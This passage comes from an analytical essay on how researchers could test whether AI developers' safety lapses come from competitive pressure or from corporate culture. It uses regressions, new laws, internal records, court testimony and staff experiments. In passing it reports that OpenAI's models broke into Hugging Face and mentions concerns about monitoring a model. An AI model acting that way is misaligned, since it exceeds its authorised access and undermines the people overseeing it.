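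Researchers can estimate a separate β for each developer, which measures how strongly it responds to pressure. Premise 2 of the argument from pressure, that developers lapse when pressure is high, requires β to be above zero. Premise 3, that developers under equal pressure lapse about equally, requires them to have similar constants and similar βs. In this example, A and B have the same positive β, but B's lapse rate is 30 percentage points higher at both levels of pressure, so premise 2 holds and premise 3 fails.

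The developer's constant can't account for changes in the company's culture. If a company replaces its safety leadership halfway through the period studied, researchers may need one constant for the years before the change and another for the years after.

They might also add a constant for each period, bₜ, where t is the quarter in which the release took place. This accounts for anything that affected all developers at once, such as a new law. But it also removes any pressure that all developers share. To see why, split pressure into a shared part, S, and a part specific to the developer, Q:

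bₜ + βPᵢᵣ = bₜ + β(Sₜ + Qᵢᵣ) = (bₜ + βSₜ) + βQᵢᵣ

The terms in the last pair of brackets are the same for every release in that quarter. The researchers therefore can't separate the effect of shared pressure from that of other events, and they can estimate β only from Q. Suppose a price war put equal pressure on every developer and the lapse rate rose from 20% to 40% for all of them. The quarter's constant would rise by 20 percentage points, and the estimate of β would not change.

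Much competitive pressure affects several developers at once. When Google launches a model, it puts pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI on the same day. In a regression with period constants, a β near zero would therefore show only that developers under more pressure than their rivals in the same quarter were no more likely to lapse, not that competition is harmless. Without the period constants, researchers might blame pressure for the effects of something else that happened that quarter. They should report results with and without the constants.

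It is also hard to compare groups of developers when there are so few. Releases by one developer have a lot in common, so 20 releases from OpenAI are not 20 independent pieces of evidence about companies like OpenAI. Zhu faced a similar problem because hundreds of changes came from only eight revisions. Developers had explained three of the revisions in prose and five in lists. There are 56 ways to divide eight revisions into groups of three and five. Zhu compared the actual difference between the groups with the differences under all 56, and found that a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance.

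Three of the five developers depend on outside investors and two do not. There are only ten ways to divide five developers into groups of three and two, so even the most extreme result would have a one-in-ten chance of arising at random. This test could therefore never reach the conventional 5% significance threshold.

### Splitting the variation, as economists did for profits

Economists and management researchers have similarly debated whether a company's profits depend more on its industry or on the company itself. They treat each business's profit in a given year as the overall average plus separate amounts for the year, the industry, the parent company, the particular business and everything else. They estimate how much of the variance in profits comes from each.

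Rumelt (1991), in *How much does industry matter?*, found that lasting differences between individual businesses mattered far more than their industries, and that parent companies hardly mattered at all. McGahan and Porter (1997), in *How Much Does Industry Matter, Really?*, found a larger role for industry, although the particular business still mattered most. The year accounted for only 2% of the variance in their data. Vanneste (2017), in *How Much Do Industry, Corporation, and Business Matter, Really?*, combined the results of 16 studies. The figures for Rumelt below come from one of two samples, as reported by Bowman and Helfat (2001), in *Does Corporate Strategy Matter?*

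| Share of the variance in profits | Particular business | Industry | Parent company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumelt | 47% | 7%, plus 9% for an industry's good and bad years | 0% |
| McGahan and Porter | 32% | 19% | 4% |
| Vanneste | 36% | 8% | 14% |

Researchers could divide the variation in lapses into a share explained by the developer, a share explained by the period, and a remainder. A large developer share would show that some developers persistently lapse more than others, which would count against premise 3 if those developers were all under similar pressure.

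It would not show that culture was the reason. A developer might lapse more often because it is always short of money, has made more promises or attracts more scrutiny. Bowman and Helfat make the same point about profits. The share due to a particular business may reflect accidents of its history as well as its strategy, so the size of the share can't show how much strategy matters.

A small developer share would not rule out culture as a cause either. The method measures differences between developers, so if every developer were equally careless, the developer share would be zero. McGahan and Porter could estimate the effect of industry because their data covered 628 industries. Frontier AI is a single industry, so the method could not separate bad habits common to all its developers from the overall average.

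The situational explanation is just as hard to match to one share. Pressure on every developer in the same quarter would add to the period share, constant pressure on a developer that is always behind its rivals would add to the developer share, and a sudden threat to one company would add to the remainder.

The shares can also look misleadingly small because each release either has a lapse or doesn't. Suppose half the developers lapse at 10% of their releases and the other half at 30%. The second group is three times as likely to lapse, but the difference between the groups accounts for only about 6% of the total variance. Nearly all the rest comes from the unpredictability of individual releases. Readers used to the figures for profits might wrongly conclude that the choice of developer hardly matters.

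Luck can have the opposite effect, making similar developers look different. If five developers each made ten releases and all had the same 20% chance of a lapse per release, the best and worst records would typically differ by about three lapses. Fitza (2017) argues in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that much of what researchers attribute to chief executives is chance of this kind. Quigley and Graffin (2017) dispute this and argue that researchers still find a real effect when they use better methods.

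The method used to divide the variance also matters. Vanneste simulated profits that depended equally on the industry and the particular business. With two businesses in each industry, one common method attributed 51% of the variation to industry and 19% to the business. With 167 businesses in each, it attributed 33% to industry and 38% to the business. Skuras and co-authors also warn that sparse data can exaggerate some of the shares. Because there are so few AI developers, researchers should publish the raw lapse rates alongside any division of the variance.

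### Too few releases

All these methods need more data than the industry has produced. Suppose the lapse rate is 20% under low pressure and 40% under high pressure. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about

7.85 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 80

releases at each level of pressure, or 160 in all. The 7.85 comes from the chosen threshold and chance of detection. If three-quarters of releases happened under high pressure, the total would rise to about 190.

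If the five leading American developers together launch between 12 and 30 major models a year, they have launched roughly 40 to 100 since the first White House pledge in July 2023. Some of those launches can't be used because they came before the developer had published the relevant promise. Even with 100 launches, split evenly between high and low pressure, a comparison could miss an increase in the rate of broken promises unless it rose from 20% to at least about 45%. The estimated difference would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

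Researchers could include minor models, but fewer promises apply to them and developers may be under less pressure to release them. Coding several promises for each release would help more. Suppose each release has five promises due, all with the lapse rates above, and the correlation between lapses is 0.5. The five would then provide as much information as about 1.7 independent promises, so 100 releases would provide as much as about 170 releases with one promise each. That might be just enough, although this estimate ignores the similarity between releases by the same developer. For promises with a deadline, recording how many days late the developer was would also provide more information than recording only whether it met the deadline.

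Dilutions are no easier to study. Zhu traced 306 changes to existing commitments, of which 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The changes came from only 12 revisions, so a study of timing would have 12 dates to work with, some of them from developers outside the main race.

### Lapses nobody sees and launches timed in reply

Uneven scrutiny can distort these estimates badly. Suppose developers lapse at 30% of releases regardless of pressure, but journalists discover 90% of lapses in high-pressure periods and only 50% in low-pressure ones. The recorded rates would be 27% and 15%, and pressure would seem to nearly double the risk. If developers under pressure took more care to hide their lapses, the bias would go the other way.

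The best protection is to study promises that anyone can check, such as a promise to publish a safety report by release day. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer ran a promised test properly.

To identify dilutions, researchers should compare the documents themselves rather than rely on developers' announcements. Zhu found that developers left 30% of material changes out of their own accounts and only partly announced another 34%. The combined share was 70% for weakened or removed commitments and 52% for strengthened ones. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Anthropic withdrew three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so outsiders can't check its summary of what changed. Researchers therefore need to save each document when it appears.

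Launches timed in response to one another are harder to deal with. A case-crossover study or a regression treats the rival's launch as the cause and the developer's behaviour as the effect. But a rival that hears a developer is about to release a model may launch its own first. The rival's launch would then appear to come before the lapse, even though the developer had already skipped the safety work.

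One remedy is to measure pressure well before the release, for example by the developer's position in the capability rankings 60 days earlier. Another is to use only rival launches timed for unrelated reasons, such as to coincide with an annual conference announced months ahead. This works only if the conference affects the developer's safety work solely through competition, and it would leave very few launches to study.

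Researchers can also check whether lapses are linked to rival launches in the two weeks that follow. A developer can't have been reacting to a launch that hadn't happened yet, so an equally strong link to launches before and after a lapse would suggest that developers were all releasing models in the same season. It could also mean that the developer expected the rival's launch and hurried to beat it, as the families suing OpenAI allege about GPT-4o. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need records of what the developer expected.

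### Choosing the analysis before seeing the answer

Researchers have many reasonable choices to make, such as whether to count DeepSeek as a rival, and each can change the result. Suppose they try two lists of rivals, three lengths of window, three definitions of a major model and two ways of treating disputed cases, for a total of 36 analyses. Even if launches had no effect, about two of the 36 would pass the 5% threshold on average, and a researcher could publish one of those in good faith.

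They should therefore publish a plan before anyone combines the lapse data with the calendar of launches. The plan should define what counts as a lapse and name the rivals, the main measure of pressure, the window and the statistical test. Zhu fixed the coding rules early, but only after a first attempt had exposed six unclear points. Later checks still changed 125 of the decisions about whether a developer had announced a change. Zhu also published the main results under the earlier decisions, so readers can see how much the corrections mattered.

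Anyone qualified to write a plan now already knows about the famous lapses and the launches that preceded them, so the plan can't be completely blind to the outcomes. Researchers could develop their methods on past releases and reserve the real test for releases after the plan is published. At 30 major launches a year, however, collecting 160 would take more than five years, and the developers and their promises may have changed greatly by then. A faster option is to analyse the existing releases under all 36 combinations and publish every result.

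The plan should also state which results would count against each explanation. If high pressure were estimated to raise the lapse rate by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3 points, competitive pressure could explain only a small part of a 30% lapse rate. With a margin of 17 points, the same estimate would be compatible both with no effect and with an effect large enough to double the lapse rate from 20% to 40%.

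## Evidence from new laws, internal records and staff experiments

Comparing lapse rates at high and low pressure takes about 160 releases, which developers may need years to make. Other methods let researchers learn more from a few events. When a new law takes effect, the consequences of breaking a promise change on a publicly known date. Internal records can show who made a decision and what worried them at the time. Researchers can also give hundreds of employees the same hypothetical decision, varying only whether a rival has just launched a model.

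### Promises that became legal duties

Developers wrote their safety frameworks voluntarily, but Williams and Freund note that legislators in California, New York and the European Union then built laws on them. Governor Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The EU's AI Act is also binding, and developers can show that they comply with it by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025.

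| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models. The safety duties apply to the most capable models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
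| Main safety duties | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents | Assess and reduce severe risks, protect models against theft, report serious incidents |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, and in some cases only 24 hours, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The EU code asks its signatories to send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, though the EU AI Act still binds Meta. SB 53 is more useful to outside researchers because it requires developers to publish their reports. Under the code, the regulator may be the only one who knows that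 a report is late.

### Comparing promises inside and outside the law

A difference-in-differences study compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Here, one group would be promises that SB 53 made into legal requirements, such as publishing a safety report with each new model, and the other would be promises it left voluntary, such as funding research on AI's effects on society.

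Suppose developers broke 30% of the first group before the law and 15% afterwards, while the rate for the second group rose from 25% to 35%. The estimated effect of the law is

(15 − 30) − (35 − 25) = −25 percentage points.

A simple before-and-after comparison would give 15 points, and would miss the fact that developers were becoming less reliable in general.

The calculation assumes that the two rates would have moved in parallel without the law. Researchers can check whether they moved in parallel in 2024 and 2025, but not whether they would have continued to. The shortage of data is also still a problem. With 20 promises in each of the four groups, the 25-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 38 points. Measuring how many days late each report was would help.

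Developers can also influence which promises the law covers, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes under SB 53 but decides what goes in it. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI designated its newer governance framework as the one that applies under the law. Researchers should therefore sort promises by their status before the law was signed. Otherwise, the group of legally binding promises will contain mainly those that developers expected to keep.

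Anyone measuring SB 53's effect should count weakened commitments as well as broken ones. The law lets a developer rewrite its safety framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore avoid a fine by promising less, and the breach rate would fall without anyone taking more care. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though it gave reasons other than the law.

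The main flaw in using new laws as evidence is that they change penalties as well as competitive pressure. When every developer has to publish a safety report, none loses ground to its rivals by writing one, so competitive pressure falls. But each developer also faces a fine for not publishing, which can make even a careless company report on time. A drop in lapses would therefore be consistent with either competitive pressure or carelessness as the original cause.

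The million-dollar fine is roughly what OpenAI expected to burn in cash every 12 minutes in 2026, so the money alone is unlikely to have much effect on it. Bad publicity and lawsuits may matter more, especially to a company about to sell shares.

The EU's timetable could better separate the effect of common rules from the effect of penalties. Developers had common duties from August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until August 2026. If they became more careful when the duties began, the common rules probably helped, although some developers may have been preparing for the fines. If they improved only in August 2026, the penalties would look more important. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in late July 2026, days before the Commission could issue fines, which gave every developer another reason to be careful.

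Another possibility is to wait for a rival to cross SB 53's revenue threshold. Developers already above it would face the same penalties as before, but one more competitor would have to follow the rules. Few rivals will cross the threshold, and one growing that fast also puts more pressure on everyone else.

Developers' lobbying makes all of these comparisons harder to interpret. A California State Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and several technology industry groups among its opponents. If legislators chose duties that developers were already fulfilling, the law could not have improved their conduct much.

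OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in had not triggered any of the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for similar conduct in models still in training or evaluation. If California agrees, researchers will have another date to study, though a developer will again have helped to choose it.

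### A rival's surprise launch

A rival's surprise launch isolates competitive pressure better than a new law does, because it leaves penalties unchanged. But the launch must be independent of the developer's plans, meaning that the developer did not expect it and the rival did not time it to beat the developer's release. The slowdown that developers endorsed in autumn 2026 does not meet this condition because they chose it themselves.

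DeepSeek's release of its R1 model on 20 January 2025 is a better candidate. American developers knew the company, but few people expected its model to be so strong and so cheap. A week later, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched Deep Research on 2 February and published its safety report weeks late.

OpenAI released o3-mini and its safety report together on 31 January, which makes it less certain that Deep Research's launch without a report was the response to pressure it looks like. OpenAI had announced in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, so its testers had a date to work towards. Perhaps OpenAI brought Deep Research forward and left no time for its report, or perhaps it had never planned to publish that report at launch. OpenAI's release plans from before 20 January would show which happened.

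Those plans would also be a better measure of the effect than the lapse itself. Researchers could compare the testing time a developer scheduled before the surprise with the time it allowed afterwards. A cut from four weeks to one would be some evidence of the effect even if the developer broke no promise.

### Tracing one decision through internal records

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single event. Researchers list the evidence that each explanation predicts and then look for it in the records. In his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera asks how certain the evidence would be if the explanation were true, and how unlikely it would be if the explanation were false. Researchers can rule out an explanation if they fail to find evidence that it makes certain, and can nearly prove it if they find evidence that hardly any other explanation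 could produce.

Everyone agrees that OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week in May 2024. Families suing the company allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google.

| Record | What competitive pressure predicts | What a careless culture predicts | How much it would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch and test plans from before OpenAI learned of Google's event | A later launch with more time for tests | About one week for tests already | Decisive on Google's role. Google can't have shortened tests that were already this short |
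| A dated message moving the launch because of Google | Likely, unless people discussed it aloud | Unlikely | Nearly decisive on the date if found, but weak evidence if missing |
| Test records from launches with no close rival | Longer and more complete tests | Short or skipped tests there too | Strong, if the models and teams were comparable |
| Leaders' replies to requests for more time | They mention the cost of falling behind | They treat the tests as a formality | Suggestive, because a rival is also a convenient excuse |
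| General messages worrying about Google | Many | Also many | Merely suggestive |

These records differ in value as evidence, which can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose there is a 40% chance of finding a message that moves the launch date because of Google if competition was the cause, and a 2% chance if it wasn't. Finding the message multiplies the odds that competition was the cause by 20, while not finding it multiplies them by about 0.6. Messages expressing general worries about Google might turn up in 95% of cases where competition was the cause and 85% where it wasn't, so finding even many of them multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

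Even a message from Altman moving the launch would show only that OpenAI reacted to Google, not that most organizations would have cut their tests in response, as the situational explanation claims. To test that claim, researchers would need similar records from a developer that faced a rival's launch and kept its test schedule.

### What court cases have made public

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced the largest public collection of the company's internal records so far. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. A jury in Oakland found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The exhibits include emails between Altman and former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and diary entries by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to techyes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026).

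Several witnesses described OpenAI bypassing its own safety reviews. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She said that the model posed no huge risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents.

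Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Helen Toner's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo may concern the same episode, so the two accounts shouldn't automatically count as separate violations.

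This testimony supports the dispositional explanation more than the situational one, because OpenAI had no close rival at the time. OpenAI also led the market when it released ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, said the board had voiced "extreme concern" that the release happened without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

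But the witnesses described breaches of internal rules, not of public commitments, and Microsoft, not OpenAI, deployed the model in India. Some witnesses also had interests of their own. Murati now runs a competing company, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Still, parts of the testimony helped OpenAI. Murati said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, and Campbell agreed under questioning that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than the approach of Musk's xAI.

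Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's argument at the trial that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI. Campbell accepted that OpenAI probably needed significant funding to reach its goal. Both statements support the idea that developers are always short of money for their ambitions, but neither connects that need to a particular lapse. Altman also had an interest in making his argument, because he had to defend the for-profit structure in court.

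The published record of the Musk-OpenAI case is a poor place to look for test schedules because lawyers chose the exhibits to win a dispute about OpenAI's founding mission. The judge warned them not to turn the case into a debate on AI safety, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. The families' lawsuits over GPT-4o are more promising because the launch date is central to their allegations and their lawyers can demand documents about it.

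Regulators can also subpoena documents, but they usually keep them confidential unless they bring a case. Researchers who want to study how developers make decisions will probably have to wait for a lawsuit or get access from a developer, as METR did.

Outsiders can't safely rely on developers' public statements to fill the gap. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined how companies responded to risks that outside evaluators had found in their models. For 154 of 179 significant findings, or 86%, the company had published no specific and proportionate response. Some companies may have fixed the problem without announcing it or crediting the evaluator. Outsiders can't tell these cases from neglect, although the two would support opposite conclusions about a company's culture.

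### Asking staff to judge invented releases

In a vignette experiment, people read a short description of an invented situation and say what they would do. Researchers vary the details at random, so any difference in the average answers between versions must come from those details or from chance.

For this question, a vignette might describe a model that is ready to launch except for one promised test, which would take three more weeks. Each participant would see a random combination of the following:

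- A rival launched a better model yesterday, or no launch is expected for months.
- The company has enough cash for six months, or for three years.
- The chief executive has said that the launch date is fixed, or has recently praised a team for delaying a launch.

Participants would say whether they would recommend launching on time and what they think their employer would do. The second question matters because people may find it easier to be honest about their employer than about themselves.

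Two hundred participants judging six cases each would provide 1,200 answers. If 50% recommended launching after a rival's launch and 40% recommended it when no rival had launched, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 percentage points, or somewhat more because each person's answers tend to be similar. The margin from 100 real releases would be 17 points.

The situational explanation predicts that a rival's launch will shift the answers by similar amounts at every developer. If staff at one developer hardly react while staff at another abandon the test, the difference probably comes from the organizations or from the kind of people they hire. If the chief executive's message changes the answers more than the rival or the cash does, that also supports the cultural explanation, since leaders' signals are part of culture.

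Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with AI developers' staff, but researchers have run related ones elsewhere. Probst (2002), in *Layoffs and Tradeoffs*, had students work in a simulated company and threatened some of them with layoffs. Those students produced more than the others but broke more safety rules and did lower-quality work.

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes an experiment in which people, including NASA staff, assessed the manager of an invented space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants judged the manager whose mission escaped by luck more like the one who succeeded than the one who failed. Staff at an AI developer who have seen several rushed tests end well may likewise conclude that rushing is safe. A vignette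 about an AI launch should therefore include the outcomes of earlier launches.

Darley and Batson (1973) tested the effect of hurry on behaviour in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*. They sent 40 theology students to give a talk in another building, and on the way each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who were running late. The students' type of religious belief did not predict who stopped. The study is small and does not involve technology, but it shows how time pressure can outweigh differences between people who all believe in helping others.

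### When answers differ from conduct

People who respond to a hypothetical scenario lose nothing by choosing the admirable option. *To Defy or Not to Defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) compared such responses with actual behavior. An experimenter asked 149 students to help recruit their friends for a plainly unethical study, and gave them a way to report it to an ethics committee. About 77% complied and 9% reported it. When the researchers described the same situation to 138 other students, only 4% expected to comply and 65% expected to report it.

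Vignettes predict behavior better when the honest answer isn't embarrassing. Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2004) sent actors posing as patients to doctors, who carried out 73% of the recommended steps. The doctors scored 68% on similar written cases. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) compared survey answers with real votes on citizenship applications in Swiss towns. In their best survey design, the estimated effect of each fact about an applicant was, on average, within about two percentage points of its effect on the votes.

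Because staff may exaggerate their caution, the share who say they would delay a launch is probably too high, perhaps by a lot. The difference that a rival's launch makes to their answers is more trustworthy, provided they exaggerate about equally whether or not the rival launches. But a participant who guesses that the study is about competition could deliberately resist competitive pressure in their answers. Researchers can reduce this risk by showing each participant only one version of the rival's behaviour and mixing in irrelevant details.

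An experiment on individuals also doesn't show how a company makes decisions. A cautious tester has little influence if the chief executive has already announced the release date. Researchers would learn more by giving groups of testers, product managers and executives a case to decide together, though few executives would have time to take part.

### Who is willing to speak

Vignette studies and interviews both depend on employees feeling able to answer candidly. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who were members of its safety staff. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

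OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose details or connect the dismissals to METR or the break-in. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

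The researchers gave different accounts:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it.
- Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Their joint letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with people at other companies.

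In the letter, published on 8 October, they also denied leaking to a news site concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They said colleagues were becoming afraid to speak because the dismissals were so abrupt.

A few records could help test these accounts. Wang's request to remove her email access should have left a dated record. OpenAI's written rules on sharing information with METR would show whether Korbak broke them. Records of how OpenAI had treated people outside the safety team who broke the same rules would be even more useful. If it had only warned them, the researchers' account would become more plausible, and the dismissals would be evidence of a culture that punishes bad news. If it had dismissed them too, OpenAI's account would become more plausible.

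Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, employees who don't know the reasons may become more careful about what they tell outsiders, which can badly distort comparisons between developers. Suppose 30% of the staff at each of two companies have seen a safety test cut short. If 80% of those witnesses at the first company would say so in a survey, but only 20% at the second, the recorded rates would be 24% and 6%, and the second company would look four times as careful because its staff are afraid to speak.

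Under SB 53, developers may not stop certain safety staff from reporting serious dangers or violations of the law to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. The protection does not extend to answers to an academic's questionnaire. OpenAI insiders had asked for stronger protection in a June 2024 open letter. The company replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

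People who have left a company can speak more freely, but they are not a representative sample. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race to build powerful AI. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he was due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October, after its speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. Someone who resigns over the race is more likely than a contented colleague to blame it for every lapse. Some current employees also speak up. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior Anthropic employee publicly agreed with a researcher who had just quit.

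Researchers can protect current staff with a list experiment, in which nobody has to say individually what they have seen. Half the participants see four harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have seen a safety test cut short to meet a launch date". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% of the staff have seen it happen, but nobody can tell which ones. The method needs many more participants than a direct question, and a safety team may have only a few dozen people. An outside organization would also have to run the survey, because staff who fear their employer are unlikely to trust its questionnaire.

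## When a developer's culture shapes the pressure it faces

A developer's culture can affect how much competitive pressure it comes under and how threatening its rivals look, and years of pressure can change the culture. So even if internal records proved that pressure caused a particular lapse, it would not automatically follow that the lapse reveals little about the developer's safety culture. The argument from pressure rests on the assumption that pressure arises regardless of a developer's habits.

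In the invented figures used earlier, 80% of careless developers and 70% of careful ones lapse under heavy pressure, so a lapse multiplies the odds that a developer is careless by only 1.14. If careless developers also make 60% of their releases under heavy pressure, while careful ones make only 30%, then lapses under heavy pressure occur at 48% of careless developers' releases (0.6 × 0.8) and 21% of careful ones' (0.3 × 0.7). Finding such a lapse now multiplies the odds by about 2.3. Most of that increase comes from the pressure, which is itself evidence of carelessness because careless developers face it more often. If the pressure clearly came from outside, as with DeepSeek's surprise launch of R1, the multiplier falls back to 1.14.

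### Pressure that a developer chooses

A developer decides how much to spend, whose money to take, what to promise and when to launch. Even if Google's plans influenced GPT-4o's launch date, OpenAI's leaders chose to react to them. Anthropic committed to buying huge amounts of computing power, so it needed far more revenue than it would have if it had committed to less. A developer can even cause itself to break a commitment, for example by promising three weeks of testing and then announcing a launch two weeks away.

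A developer can have good reasons to accept competitive pressure. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach describes the reasoning behind Anthropic's strategy, which is that less careful developers will set the standard at the frontier if those that care about safety don't compete there. A leading developer can also hire the best safety researchers, and rivals may copy its practices. These reasons support staying near the frontier much more than they support any particular launch date or spending commitment. Observers can therefore ask whether a developer took on more pressure than its strategy required.

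It can be hard to establish who chose the pressure, even after an official investigation. NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart just after launch in January 1986, killing its crew. A presidential commission found that NASA had sped up its launch schedule without enough resources, and it held the agency's leaders responsible. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the disaster for a decade, points out in *System Effects* that those leaders were trying to live within budgets set by the White House and Congress. She later worked for the board that investigated the 2003 loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, and that board held the White House and Congress responsible too. NASA's leaders chose the schedule, but politicians had narrowed their options.

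### The same launch can look more or less threatening

OpenAI had declared a "code red" before the one over Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A company that treats every strong competitor as an emergency will feel more pressure over a year than a calmer company facing the same launches.

Researchers comparing developers should therefore measure competitive pressure more by outside facts, such as launch dates and gaps in capability, than by a company's own sense of alarm. If they counted anxious memos, a company that alarms easily would appear to be under more pressure, which would seem to excuse more of its lapses. With an outside measure, its overreaction would show up as a higher lapse rate at the same level of pressure.

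One developer's culture is also part of its rivals' circumstances. In Armstrong's race model, if the follower starts to care twice as much about losing, the leader may have to halve its level of safety. The leader could then truthfully blame its circumstances for the reduction, but those circumstances would include the follower's culture.

### How pressure changes habits

Safety researchers call the gradual loss of caution under pressure "drift". Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described a workplace as a space with three boundaries. Crossing one bankrupts the organization, crossing another gives staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third causes an accident. Managers push staff away from bankruptcy, and the wish to save effort pushes them away from overwork. As staff try small variations in how they work, both pressures move them towards the accident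 boundary.

An organization can become unsafe without anyone deciding that it should. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, so people can neglect one without any visible result. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for passenger numbers, timetables and docking procedures each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. Safety campaigns can counter this drift toward danger, but only while someone keeps them going. A later computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift, which shows that the theory is coherent but not how often real organizations behave this way.

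The Challenger disaster is the best-documented case. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she expected to find misconduct but concluded that the cause was a mistake. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Engineers first treated the damage as a warning, then analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a precedent, and each successful flight strengthened it. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. Engineers and managers agreed for years that the risk was acceptable. The contractor's engineers objected only on the night before the launch, because of the cold weather.

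NASA's staff had mostly followed their own rules. After serious damage in 1985, managers placed a formal constraint on launches, and an official waived it before every remaining flight. The commission thought he was ignoring the rule, but Vaughan found that NASA issued waivers as signed documents after an extra review. An AI developer could drift in the same way without a recorded breach, by writing each new exception into its safety framework before using it.

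OpenAI's testing times shrank from six months for GPT-4 to a few days for some later models, which would fit this pattern. No catastrophe followed those releases, so each short test could have served as a precedent for the next. But testers may also have become faster with practice.

Researchers could distinguish drift from the direct effect of pressure by checking whether shortened tests get longer again when competition eases. They should if pressure alone shortened them, but they will stay short if the company's habits have changed. Drift can also reverse after a shock, and OpenAI became more cautious in some respects after its models broke into Hugging Face.

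### What psychologists learned about persons and situations

Psychologists spent decades on a similar dispute about individuals. From the 1920s onwards, studies found that the people who were most conscientious in one situation were often not the most conscientious in another, although many psychologists had assumed that a conscientious person would be conscientious nearly everywhere. Walter Mischel's criticism of broad personality traits in 1968 intensified the dispute. Defenders of traits replied that people differ reliably when researchers average their behaviour over enough situations. Lumen Learning's textbook lesson *Personality Traits* notes that traits and situations often have effects of similar size.

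Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argued that averaging discards useful information. They drew on a study of children aged 7 to 13 at a six-week summer camp, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. The observers recorded how the children reacted when another child teased them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them.

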